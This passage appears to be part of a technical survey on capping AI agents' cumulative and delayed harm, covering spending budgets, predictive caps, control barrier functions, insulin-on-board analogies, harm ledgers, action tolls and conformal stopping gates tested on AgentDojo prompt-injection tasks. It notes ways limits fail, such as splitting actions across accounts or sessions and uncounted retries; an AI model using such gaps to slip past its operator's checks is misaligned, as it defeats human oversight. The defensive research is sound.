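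Suppose the email agent reserves its daily 2 units and the mail service times out. If the runtime returned the 2 units, the agent would send the batch again, and recipients might receive it twice. If this happened every day, the agent would send 4 units a day while the log showed 2, and the load would climb towards 20. Under the full-charge rule, the agent has to wait until the next day. The mail service can reduce this delay by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the service recognise a repeated batch and avoid sending it twice.

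Retries need the same care even without a crash. *Agent libOS* counts each request to a language model as one call, however many attempts the network connection needs. This is reasonable for a model call, but an email budget should count every attempt that might have reached someone, and it shouldn't reset when the agent restarts the task. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue, and an agent has no reason to stop retrying if retries don't count against its budget.

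Restarts are dangerous if the allowance exists only in the program's memory. In the worst case for the bucket with r = 1 and b = 6, the agent has just emptied it and the load will reach 10. If the program restarts overnight with a full bucket, the agent can send another 6 units in the morning, which will take the load to 0.8 × 10 + 6 = 14. The program therefore has to keep the bucket's level in permanent storage, and should start with an empty bucket if it can't recover the level.

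Restoring a saved copy of the agent creates the same risk. As Zhang notes, restoring an earlier copy doesn't undo the agent's external actions. The restored agent therefore must not regain its earlier allowance. When *Agent libOS* starts a new branch from a saved copy, it reserves the branch's budget from the parent process's current budget.

Reservation can set aside too much money because the software has to assume the most expensive outcome. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more accurate method reserved almost exactly the right amount but added one or two seconds to each call. In a trial with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap, the software using the default estimator ran 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving about a fifth of the money unspent.

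A large reservation against a spending budget is usually a brief inconvenience, because the provider reports the actual cost when the call ends. A reservation for delayed harm has to last much longer. If a delivery report shows within minutes that only half of a batch of messages went out, the operator can safely release the reservation for the other half. But it takes about two weeks to establish whether the delivered half drew fewer complaints than expected, and until then the operator has to keep the full reservation for that half.

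### Several agents and one target

A budget check that works for one agent can fail when several agents run at once. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each checked the balance before making a call that cost 23, but recorded the cost only afterwards. All three saw the full 60, so they went ahead and spent a total of 69. This happened in all 30 runs.

The usual solution is to combine checking the budget and reserving from it into a single step that only one agent can perform at a time. With an estimate of 31 per call, the first agent's reservation left 29 of the budget of 60, so the program refused the other two agents. This kept spending within the budget, but one of the refused calls would have fit, because two calls would have used only 46.

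Another solution is to divide the budget among the agents in advance. When three agents each received 20, no share was large enough for a call. With a total budget of 100, each received 33 and all three calls ran. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that tries to use the same share twice. A correctly written lock prevented overspending equally well, so the compiler's advantage is that it catches the mistake when a programmer forgets the lock.

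Ye and Tan's general rule for such divisions is that the budgets an agent hands out when it delegates work must not add up to more than its own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever an agent leaves unused to a common pool. They report no violation of the rule in 50 trials. One of those trials included the agent that used 56,000 tokens, so the result shows only that the allocations added up correctly, not that every agent stayed within its share.

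These methods assume that somebody has set one budget for the whole group. Without it, ten email agents that each keep to 2 units a day would push the company's load towards 100.

The operator can keep the group's allowance in a shared counter or give each agent a tenth of it. The worst-case loads from separate buckets add up, so ten buckets with r = 0.1 and b = 0.6 are as safe together as one with r = 1 and b = 6. Dividing the allowance wastes the share of any agent that has nothing to send. A shared counter avoids this waste, but every agent must be able to reach it, including those on other machines. Khan's Rust budget works only within a single running program, and the version for several machines is still a sketch. When the agents belong to different companies, the target may be the only party that sees all their actions.

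Commercial platforms have begun to offer limits that cover more than one action. In August 2026, Amazon's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced two such features for AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. Both work outside the agent's code, at a gateway that all its calls pass through. The first lets an operator write policies about a sequence of actions. A policy can add up what an agent has spent in a session and block the next purchase once the total reaches the budget, even if that purchase is small enough to pass on its own. The second limits each user's requests, language-model tokens and connection time, per second or per minute.

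The spending policy addresses a real gap. In Amazon's example, an agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. However, the announcement contains no test results, and neither feature is suited to a load that fades slowly. A session total leaves out earlier sessions, so an agent that starts a new session every morning could add to yesterday's load with a full budget. Limits per user don't protect a target that many users' agents can reach. Limits per minute cover too short a period for effects that last for weeks, because an agent restricted to one email a minute can still send 1,440 a day. An operator using such a service would also need to keep a longer-running count for each target.

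### Limits on money and limits on harm

Almost all of this software limits tokens, calls or money. Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, with and without limits on tokens and rounds of revision. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the limits and 60.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size.

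None of those figures measures harm, since an agent can message every customer using very few tokens. A spending cap limits harm only if each harmful action has a known minimum price. If a unit of email costs at least $5, a cap of $10 a day limits the email agent to 2 units a day. If the price falls to $1, the same cap allows 10 units a day, and the load rises towards 50.

The same enforcement methods apply if the operator changes what is counted. The email agent's operator can reserve part of the email budget before each batch, deduct the full amount when a delivery is uncertain, and keep the count through a restart. The operator must use the response curve to set the size of each deduction, because no provider's bill gives a figure for the harm.

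## Capping the next action by the effects still to come

A fixed limit has to be low enough to keep harm acceptable under the most harmful pattern of actions it permits, even if the agent never acts that way. A model-based cap is based on what the agent has actually done. Before each action, the software predicts how much load past actions will leave when the new action takes effect, and permits only what can be added without exceeding the maximum load.

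### Calculating the cap

On day t, the email agent knows today's load and the two batches that have yet to draw complaints, u(t−2) and u(t−1). A batch sent today starts drawing complaints on day t+3, so the software applies the load equation three times:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t−2)

x(t+2) = 0.64 x(t) + 0.8 u(t−2) + u(t−1)

x(t+3) = 0.512 x(t) + 0.64 u(t−2) + 0.8 u(t−1) + u(t)

Today's batch appears only in the last line, so that is the line the cap has to control:

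0.512 x(t) + 0.64 u(t−2) + 0.8 u(t−1) + u(t) ≤ 10

With no earlier batches, this rule permits 10 units on day 0. On day 1, that batch counts as 8 units, so the rule permits 2 more. On day 2, the past batches count for 0.64 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 8 units, so the rule again permits 2. The load reaches 10 on day 3 and stays there as long as the agent sends 2 units a day. Over the first three days, the agent sends 14 units, compared with 30 under the naive rule.

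An agent that has always kept to the cap always has an allowed next action. Yesterday's prediction was at most 10, and it fades to at most 8 by today, which leaves room for at least 2 units.

Checking a single day is enough here because a batch has its largest effect on the day its complaints begin. Suppose instead that each unit added 0.5 to the load on the third day and 1 on the fourth. A check of the third day alone would permit a first batch of 20, and the load would reach 20 a day later. When effects build up before they fade, the software has to check every later day and use the smallest result:

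u(t) ≤ smallest value of (L − P(t+j)) / g(j)

Here P(t+j) is the load that past actions alone will produce on day t+j, and g(j) is the value of the response curve j days after an action. In this example, the fourth day gives the smallest result, which limits the first batch to 10.

### Comparison with the fixed limits

Suppose the email agent has a backlog of 30 units after a long quiet spell. The table shows how quickly it can clear the backlog under the cap and under three of the fixed limits from the same example.

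| Limit | Sent on day 0 | Sent by the end of day 6 | Day the backlog is cleared | Highest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive cap | 10 | 22 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Bucket with r = 2, b = 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 9.6 |
| 7.90 units in any seven days | 7.90 | 7.90 | 21 | 9.9 |
| Bucket with r = 1, b = 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 6.0 |

The cap's advantage is that the agent can use the room that opens up during a quiet spell. In the long run, the cap permits an average of 2 units a day, the same as the smaller bucket. But if the agent has been sending 2 units a day and then pauses for three days, it can send 5.9 units on the fourth.

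The cap also works without readings of the load, using the running total from the drug-dosing study, which needs only the agent's own log. With today's batch included, this total is the load predicted for day t+3:

p(t) = 0.8 p(t−1) + u(t)

Used this way, the cap works like a token bucket that holds 10 units, except that each morning it regains a fifth of whatever is missing instead of a fixed amount.

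Readings help when the carry-over factor is wrong. Suppose the cap assumes 0.8 but the true factor is 0.9. An agent working from the log alone would keep sending 2 units a day, and the load would climb towards 20. An agent with readings cuts back when it sees the higher load, and the load settles at about 13.2. That is still a breach, so the operator needs a cautious estimate of the factor even with readings. Readings also make a cautious estimate less restrictive. If the operator assumes 0.9 and the truth is 0.8, a cap with readings permits about 1.57 units a day in the long run, whereas a fixed limit permits 1.

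### Insulin on board

The best-developed use of this kind of cap is in insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take a small continuous supply (basal insulin) and larger doses (boluses) for meals and high readings. A dose acts over several hours, so someone whose glucose is still high an hour after a bolus may be tempted to take another, and the two together can push glucose dangerously low.

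Insulin on board is the sum of past doses, each weighted by the share of it that is still active:

IOB(t) = a(1) d(t−1) + a(2) d(t−2) + …

where d is a dose and a(k) is the share still active k steps later. On a linear six-hour curve, a dose loses a sixth of its original amount every hour. If a person took 4 units two hours ago and 3 units one hour ago, the insulin on board is 4 × 4/6 + 3 × 5/6 = 5.17 units. If the person's glucose and next meal call for 6 units, they can take 0.83 more. Taking the full 6 would leave 11.17 units active, nearly twice the need.

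In this calculation, the insulin on board is the pending effect, and the calculated need takes the place of the harm threshold. Unlike the mail provider's threshold, the need changes with every meal and glucose reading.

The shape of the curve noticeably affects how much more insulin the cap allows. Loop is an app that people with diabetes can build to control an insulin pump. For adults on rapid-acting insulin, LoopKit's *Custom Edits*, part of the app's documentation, lists a default curve with a 10-minute delay, a peak at 75 minutes and a duration of 360 minutes. About half of a dose remains after two hours on that curve, compared with two-thirds on the straight line. The same two doses then leave about 4.5 units active, so the cap allows 1.5 more.

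Sonzogni, Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *CHoKI-Based MPC for Blood Glucose Regulation in Artificial Pancreas*, measured the drawbacks of an insulin-on-board cap. Their controller uses model predictive control to adjust basal insulin. Every five minutes, it simulates the next hour, finds the best sequence of doses and gives only the first. It does not control meal boluses. It caps each basal dose at 500 picomoles minus the insulin on board from past boluses, which the researchers estimated with a linear six-hour curve.

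Sonzogni and colleagues ran the controller with and without the cap on eight virtual adults for three days. With the cap, low glucose stayed within recommended limits, but average glucose rose in all eight patients, by 10 to 50 mg/dL, and time in the target range fell below the recommended 70%. They attribute the higher glucose to the straight-line estimate, which always overestimated the insulin still active. Overestimating pending effects does, however, protect against low glucose.

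Two details weaken the cap. When the insulin on board exceeds 500 picomoles, the cap switches to the patient's usual basal dose, which ranged from 92 to 190 picomoles. A patient with 450 picomoles on board can therefore receive 50, while one with 550 on board can receive at least 92. Patients need some basal insulin at all times, so a cap of zero could also do harm, but always permitting the larger of the basal dose and the amount left below 500 picomoles would remove the jump. The controller can also exceed the cap at a heavy penalty, which the researchers allowed so that the calculation would always have a solution.

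### The fixed limits that insulin systems keep

Loop bases its insulin doses on a glucose forecast. It chooses a bolus that keeps predicted glucose above a safety limit set by the user, according to LoopKit's *Bolus Recommendations*. It repeats the calculation about every five minutes and limits the result to the user's maximum basal rate and maximum bolus, according to LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*. Loop calculates insulin on board by adding up the insulin delivered above or below the scheduled basal rate over six hours, according to itsmojo's *Algorithm FAQs*, a copy of the Loop documentation. Basal insulin that the app has withheld therefore counts as a negative amount.

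In its automatic-bolus mode, Loop delivers only 40% of the recommended bolus at a time by default. If nothing else changed, five doses would deliver 92% of the original recommendation. Because the dose is split, Loop can use new readings to correct its forecast before the patient has received all of it.

Since version 3.2.0, Loop has also had a fixed ceiling that stops automatic dosing from raising the insulin on board above twice the user's maximum bolus. A user with a maximum bolus of 5 units has a ceiling of 10. The ceiling doesn't apply to boluses the user starts by hand, and LoopKit explains how someone who regularly needs 15 units on board can change the multiplier in the code from two to three.

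AndroidAPS, a similar app, stops dosing while the insulin on board is above a maximum the user chooses. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* suggests starting with the average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate. For someone with an average bolus of 6 units and a highest rate of 2 units an hour, the maximum would be 12 units. The app won't accept a maximum above 3 units for a child, 12 for an adult or 40 in pregnancy. One dosing mode counts only basal insulin towards the maximum and another also counts boluses, so the same number can be a much looser limit in the first mode.

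These apps also limit the basal rate itself. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* recommends a maximum of four times the highest scheduled rate, and the app enforces an upper bound of 10 units an hour for adults. iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings* gives a default maximum of three times the highest scheduled rate, which is 6 units an hour for a user whose highest scheduled rate is 2 units an hour. iAPS also limits the carbohydrates a user can enter for a meal, to protect against mistaken entries.

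A forecast needs fixed limits beside it because its inputs can be wrong. If a user enters 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 9, the app will greatly overestimate how much insulin is needed. Subtracting the insulin on board won't correct that error. A ceiling on insulin on board doesn't depend on the meal entry, so it still limits how much insulin the app can add.

The email agent's operator can add a fixed limit in the same way. A token bucket with r = 2 and b = 10 never blocks a batch that the predictive cap would permit, because the cap permits at most 10 units on one day and an average of 2 a day after that. If the prediction software fails and permits everything, the bucket still limits the load to b + 4r = 18. A smaller bucket would give more protection but would sometimes block safe batches.

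### Control barrier functions

Control engineers use a more general form of the cap, which also covers cars, robots and other systems that change continuously. It starts with a safety margin, h(x), which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the email agent, h is 10 − x. The margin is a control barrier function if the system always has an available action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

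where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant γ times h. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts safe and always satisfies the condition stays safe. A safety filter, which is a type of shield, compares each proposed action with the condition and replaces a failing action with the closest one that passes.

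With daily steps, the condition is that the margin can shrink by at most a fraction γ of its current size each day. Setting γ to 1 gives the email cap. With γ = 0.5, the predicted load has to approach the threshold gradually, so the agent can send 5 units on day 0, then 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, falling towards 2. A smaller γ leaves more room for mistakes early on, but the agent does less useful work.

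The basic condition assumes that an action affects the system immediately. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, extend it to actions that take effect after a fixed delay, τ. The filter keeps a record of the actions from the last τ seconds and runs a model forward from the current state, using those actions, to find the state at time t + τ. It then applies the barrier condition to that predicted state:

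dh(x_p)/dt ≥ −α(h(x_p)), where x_p(t) = x(t + τ)

This works because today's action changes the predicted state immediately, so the predicted state behaves like the state of a system without a delay. Any method that keeps a delay-free system safe can therefore be used on the predicted state. The email agent's p(t) is a simple example of a predicted state.

### Effects already committed

The guarantee also requires that the actions taken before the filter was switched on keep the system safe until the filter's first action takes effect. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) write in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that the filter has "no authority" over this interval.

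Suppose the email agent follows the naive rule on days 0 and 1, and the operator installs the predictive cap on the morning of day 2. The cap permits nothing that day, but the two pending batches still raise the load to 18 on day 4. The cap permits 0.78 units on day 4, even though the load is at its peak, because it will have faded to 9.2 when the new complaints begin.

The same problem arises when the threshold changes. If the agent is sending 2 units a day and the load is 10 when the provider lowers the threshold to 8, the load will stay at 10 for two more days, whatever the agent does. An operator who expects such a change has to keep the load lower in advance.

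The filter also cannot control what other people do during the delay. Molnar and colleagues simulated a car following another and responding to commands after one second. A filter that ignored the delay broke the safety condition even when the lead car held a constant speed. A filter that predicted the following car's state, and assumed that the lead car would hold its speed, met the condition until the lead car braked. The researchers then assumed that the lead car's speed could change by at most 2.5 m/s each second. After the one-second delay, the prediction of its speed could be off by up to 2.5 m/s and the prediction of its position by up to 1.25 m. Allowing for these errors kept the system safe, with a somewhat larger gap between the cars. The position error grows with the square of the delay, so a two-second delay would require an allowance of 5 m.

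The email operator can make a similar allowance for staff who send up to half a unit a day without logging it. Older staff emails already show up in the reading, but those from today and the previous two days could add 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.8 + 1) = 1.22 to the load on day t+3, so the operator lowers the cap's limit from 10 to 8.78. The agent can then average 1.5 units a day if staff send the full half unit, the same as under the fixed limit, and 1.76 if they send nothing.

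### Conflicting limits and wrong predictions

An agent may have to satisfy a limit on its actions as well as a limit on the load, and it may be unable to satisfy both even if it could satisfy either alone. Suppose the company must send at least 3 units of notices a day. The predictive cap would soon permit only 2, so no batch size would satisfy both rules. A requirement of 1 unit a day would cause no conflict, because the cap always permits at least 2.

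Kiss and colleagues derive a test for such conflicts in systems with a delay. Their filter adjusts how fast the command changes, by a correction v. The state limit then has the form b₁v ≥ a₁, and the limit on the command has the form b₂v ≥ a₂, where the values of a and b depend on the predicted state and the current command. If b₁ and b₂ have the same sign, a large enough correction in the right direction satisfies both. If they have opposite signs, one limit sets a minimum for v and the other a maximum. Some correction satisfies both exactly when

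a₁|b₂| + a₂|b₁| ≤ 0

which means that the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If b is zero for one of the limits, v can't influence that limit, so its a must already be zero or less. When v has several components, the same test applies whenever the two limits pull in exactly opposite directions.

In their cruise-control example, the conflict can arise when the car needs to slow down faster than its maximum deceleration allows. Including the braking distance in the safety margin reduces the range of situations where the two limits can conflict.

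The paper also deals with wrong predictions. It treats the effect of a prediction error as a disturbance of at most δ to the controller, and adds a safety margin that is largest near the limit and shrinks as the system moves further inside it. If the margin's main coefficient at the limit is at least δ, the system stays within the limit. If δ is larger, the system stays within a wider region that grows with δ. The operator therefore has to know how wrong the prediction can be. The margin also makes both limits stricter, so two limits that were compatible without it may conflict.

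In a simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s approached another moving at 14 m/s, and commands took 1.2 seconds to take effect. The filter broke both the distance and acceleration limits without prediction, but kept both with an accurate prediction. When the assumed delay was 0.6 seconds, half the true value, the filter broke the distance limit unless the safety margin was added. The simulation covered only one scenario and one size of error, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't establish how large a margin other systems need.

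The same mistake affects the email agent. If its cap is set for complaints to begin after two days instead of three, then on day 2 the software no longer counts the batch of 10 from day 0 as pending, even though its complaints haven't reached the reading yet. The cap permits 8.4 units, and the load climbs to 16.4 on day 5. Assuming a four-day delay isn't safe either, because the software then allows an extra day for the current load to fade. If the agent sends 10 units on day 0 and nothing for the next three days, the cap permits 6.7 on day 4, and the load reaches 10.8 on day 7.

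The version of the cap that uses only the log avoids this problem, since the equation for p(t) doesn't contain the delay. A wrong carry-over factor affects this version more, because no reading corrects the resulting error. An operator who has readings but isn't sure of the delay can calculate both versions and use the lower result, which keeps the load within the threshold as long as either version is right. If the readings are unreliable, the operator needs a further margin for the error in the estimated load.

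### Limits that depend on past exposure

So far, the cap has depended only on the predicted load. Sometimes it should also depend on how the system reached its current state. For example, a motor that has just run hot may need to cool before it restarts.

Altunkaya, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels*, turn one such requirement into a barrier condition. They calculate a weighted average of the safety margin's past values, in which older values count less, and require

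h(t) ≥ θ × (weighted past average of h)

where θ is a fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that enforcing this also keeps h at zero or above, so the system stays within its physical limit. The proof assumes that the system starts safe and that a suitable action is always available.

They tested the method on a simulated aircraft, where h was how far the wing's angle to the airflow was below a maximum of 26 degrees, and θ was 0.4. Three flights reached nearly the same state after different histories. The filter permitted 8% of the possible control settings when h had recently fallen fastest, 50% in a middle case and 86% in the most favourable one. A filter that used only the current state, tuned to meet the same requirement, permitted 7% because it had no information about the past and so had to be strict in every case.

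The history-based filter met both requirements in all 27 further manoeuvres. A filter based on a moving average of the margin kept the aircraft within its physical limit but broke the history requirement in 17 of them. Altunkaya and colleagues used a simple linear model of the aircraft, in which control movements act without delay. They did not establish how to guarantee that limited controls can always satisfy the condition.

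This requirement can work against the goal of limiting cumulative harm. An email agent whose load has been 0 for a month has an average margin of 10, so with θ = 0.4 it has to keep a margin of 4 and can initially raise its load only to 6. An agent whose load has been 9 for a month has an average margin of 1 and can go up to 9.6. The rule restrains an agent that is using up its margin quickly, but it allows a higher load for one that has been close to the limit for a long time.

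If long exposure is itself harmful, the operator can define a second load that measures it. Suppose the mail provider also tracks a running average of complaints,

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)

and blocks the company if y exceeds 8. After a quiet spell, the agent can still send 10 units at once and hold its complaint load at 10 for about two weeks. It then has to bring the load down to 8, which means an average of 1.6 units a day instead of 2. The running average keeps rising for as long as the complaint load is above it, even after the agent stops sending, so the software has to check the predicted value of y on every later day before it permits a batch.

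## Charging an agent's actions for predicted harm

The email agent's cap depends on an equation that links each batch to a later load. No such equation exists for an office agent that reads files, edits customer records and sends messages, because its mistakes do different kinds of harm and no physical quantity rises and fades with them. The operator can still estimate how much harm each action is likely to do, put the estimates on one scale and limit their total. This requires a harm ledger, which is a running record of the actual or predicted harm charged to the agent's executed actions.

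### A ledger of expected harm

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that charges each action before it runs. CASEL is a software layer between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, it estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected harm is p × c. The layer then either executes the action directly or first sends it to an automatic check, a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or a person for approval.

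The ledger charges each directly executed action an amount r, which should be at least its expected harm. If an action's charge would take the total above a budget B, the layer escalates the action to one of the other routes instead of executing it directly.

To see why this limits expected harm, let D(t) be 1 if the layer executes the action at step t directly and 0 otherwise. Let F(t) be 1 if the action is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let G(t) be the information available at the time of the decision. Suppose that E[c(t)F(t) | G(t)] ≤ r(t) for every directly executed action, and that the charges never add up to more than B. Then

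E[ Σ D(t)c(t)F(t) ] = E[ Σ D(t) E[c(t)F(t) | G(t)] ]

≤ E[ Σ D(t)r(t) ] ≤ B

The first line replaces each action's harm with its expected value at the time of the decision, which leaves the overall average unchanged. The second line uses the two assumptions. The actions don't have to be independent of one another.

The office agent's operator might use these invented charges, with a budget of 0.08 per run.

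| Action | Highest plausible chance of error | Consequence | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 2% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Edit a record | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Send a message outside the company | 3% | 0.8 | 0.024 |

Ten reads, two edits and one message have a total predicted harm of 0.074. A second message would bring the total to 0.098, so a person would have to approve it. The agent could instead do six more reads without approval.

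The budget limits only the average harm over many runs. One misdirected message does 0.8 of harm, ten times the budget, and the ledger allows a 3% chance of it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instead compares the remaining budget with an estimate of tail risk, the harm in the worst outcomes. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the agent must propose a different action. If the two are equal, the agent may take the action, but the workflow then ends.

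### Why an accurate estimate can still undercharge

Zhang and colleagues warn that the proof needs an upper bound at every step, which a calibrated estimate doesn't provide. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, 4% of the actions it rates at 4% risk go wrong. That can be true even if half of those actions carry a 1% risk and the other half 7%. An agent whose work consists mostly of the riskier half would do up to 1.75 times as much harm as the ledger charged.

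In their simulation, which charged each action a calibrated estimate of its harm, the true expected harm exceeded the charge on 54% of directly executed steps. Overcharging on other steps offset most of the difference, so harm from direct execution exceeded the budget by 10% when the budget was 0.04 and by 2% when it was 0.08. Actions that went through a check, a sandbox or an approval added another 0.086 of harm, which the ledger doesn't count. At the larger budget, this more than doubled the total harm.

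The ledger also made the system less safe. Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. With the same amount of computation, 7.02% of runs included a seriously harmful action without the ledger, compared with 11.82% with it. When the ledger fills up late in a run, the system sends even low-risk actions for checking, which uses effort that would do more good elsewhere. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the system sent only 4.3% of actions to a person with the ledger, compared with 8.7% without it.

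All these figures depend on assumptions about how well each check works. The simulation also adds harms together without a threshold, so it is weak evidence about cases where a small extra harm matters more after many others. The simulation is still a good reason not to use a ledger to decide which actions to scrutinize. An operator can allocate scrutiny by the risk of each action and keep the ledger as a backstop.

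### Pricing actions as insurance

Insurers charge more than the average loss when they cover rare, large losses. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing an agent's actions the same way. The toll for each action with outside effects is the risk of executing it minus the risk of executing a safe default. The safe default is a less committing version of the same action, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. A contract fixes this default in advance, so the operator can't choose the comparison that makes the toll smallest.

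Chen's main measure of risk is

(1/γ) ln E[exp(γ × loss)]

where a larger γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the safe default loses nothing. An action with a 10% chance of losing 1 unit and an action with a 1% chance of losing 10 units both lose 0.1 on average, but their tolls are 0.13 and 1.81.

The charge for an action can also rise with the agent's exposure so far. If E is that exposure and Φ is a function that converts exposure into a charge, an action that adds ΔE incurs a charge of Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E). Over several actions, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total charge depends only on the starting and final exposure. If Φ(E) = E² and the agent starts at zero exposure, one refund of 10 units incurs a charge of 100. Ten refunds of 1 unit incur charges of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100.

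Splitting an action therefore doesn't reduce the total charge within one account, but splitting it across accounts does. Two accounts that each refund 5 units pay 25 each, or 50 in total. Chen leaves it to the contract to group everything under common control, including separate sessions and proxy agents, over a rolling period. The result also requires expected loss to depend on past actions only through total exposure. If the load from emails fades over time, this condition fails unless the contract also tracks the fading, because ten batches in a day do more harm than ten in a year.

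Before letting an action run, a gate deducts an upper estimate of its toll from a budget and does not correct the deduction later. If all the upper estimates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the true tolls stays within the budget with at least the same probability. Because tolls are set before the outcome is known, the actual harm in an unlucky run can still exceed the budget. Chen also acknowledges that obtaining valid upper estimates is the difficult part. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the tolls undermines the usual statistical methods.

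*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tests a working version of this approach with seven classes of action. Destructive changes to a database, for example, default to a log entry describing the proposed change, and large payments default to a draft for human approval. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold across four environments, from 289 to 6,457, so an operator can't reuse a budget from one kind of work for another. In a live trial on a real database, the system prevented losses from three language models when the budget was low.

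The working version assigns a toll of zero to reading, adding records and making payments below a fixed cap, so it does not count harm that accumulates across these actions. A hundred refunds just under the cap would incur no toll, although under the theory their total would incur one. An operator would need a separate limit for these classes of action.

When losses appear late, charging for them in advance limits harm much more effectively than waiting to observe them. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert prompted them all to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents once observed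 losses reached the limit, final losses were 1.03 times the limit if the breaker received loss data immediately and 2.2 times if the data arrived fifty time steps late.

A shared ledger kept every run within the limit. It charged each order 52% of its value, an amount that the loss after cancellations and refunds would exceed only 5% of the time. It also rejected most of the purchases that followed the price alert. Since the average loss was only 25% of an order's value, actual losses totaled about half the limit. If one event, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, made every order a total loss, the same orders would lose nearly twice the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore distinguish the ledger's bound on total charges, which always holds, from its bound on actual losses, which holds only if the charges are accurate and allow for shared causes of loss.

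### Setting a stopping point from past harm

The alternative to charging each action for its predicted harm is to use past runs to decide when an agent should stop. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB). It applies *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which uses past cases to choose a setting that keeps the expected loss on the next case within a chosen limit.

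1. The operator decides which events count as harm, how a scorer rates each proposed action from 0 to 1, and which thresholds to consider. None of this may change later.
2. The agent completes n episodes, or full runs of a task, without a gate, and the operator logs them.
3. For each threshold, software replays every episode up to the first action that scores above the threshold, which is where a gate would have stopped the agent. The episode's loss is 1 if harm occurred before that point and 0 otherwise.
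4. The software calculates a corrected average loss, (1 + the number of harmful episodes) / (n + 1).
5. The operator chooses the highest threshold whose corrected average is no more than the risk budget, α.

Suppose the office agent's operator has 99 episodes and a risk budget of 5%.

| Threshold | Episodes with harm before the stop | Corrected average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5% |
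| 0.7 | 9 | 10% |

The operator would choose 0.5. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next episode as harmful. This guarantees that the expected loss on the next episode is at most α if the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that the next episode could equally well have appeared anywhere among the logged ones.

The correction also sets the smallest achievable budget at 1/(n + 1). Even if none of the 99 episodes had involved harm, the corrected average would be 1%. An operator who wants a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 episodes. With fewer, the operator can still avoid harm by stopping every action, but then the agent does no work.

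Like the first ledger, CARB bounds an average, so a particular batch of episodes can exceed the budget. The replay is valid only if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. If the gate issued warnings or let the agent try again, the agent might have acted differently than it did in the logs.

### How a low step rate can hide frequent harm

Yu and colleagues tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the material it reads contains malicious instructions. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They then randomly split each model's episodes in half 200 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

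A gate calibrated to limit the share of an agent's actions that are harmful can meet that limit without reducing the share of episodes that include harm. With a 5% limit, an average of 2.7% of the Qwen2.5 agent's actions were harmful, but 13.3% of its episodes included harm, the same as with no gate. With a 10% limit, the Qwen3 agent's rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, but 22.5% of its episodes included harm, again the same as with no gate.

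If one action in a 20-action episode is harmful, the rate of harmful actions is 5%, so a 5% limit on that rate could permit harm in every such episode. Adding harmless actions lowers the rate without preventing any harm. An operator who reads that "97% of actions were safe" therefore also needs to know how many actions make up an episode.

The gates that Yu and colleagues calibrated on whole episodes kept average harm within the budget. With a 5% budget, harm occurred in 3.5% of Qwen2.5 episodes and 4.1% of Qwen3 episodes. But the Qwen3 gates stopped almost every episode at that budget, and one of the better Qwen2.5 gates let the agent finish only 16.8% of its tasks unaided, compared with 43.6% without a gate.

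Part of the problem is that a gate cannot distinguish a harmful history from a benign one when both produce the same scores. Suppose a fraction p of such cases are harmful and the gate allows the final action with probability q. The expected harm is pq, so keeping it within α requires q ≤ α/p. The gate must then also block at least 1 − α/p of the benign cases. If p is 20% and α is 5%, it must block at least three-quarters of them.

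G-CARB, the graph-based version of CARB, is designed to help the scorer tell such cases apart by giving it the records that connect a private source to an outgoing message. In a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs, it stopped every leak and no harmless runs. A scorer given the full history stopped a third of the harmless runs, and one given only the current action stopped two-thirds. But on AgentDojo, the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well, so the evidence for choosing records this way comes only from the constructed tests.

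### When the labels are late

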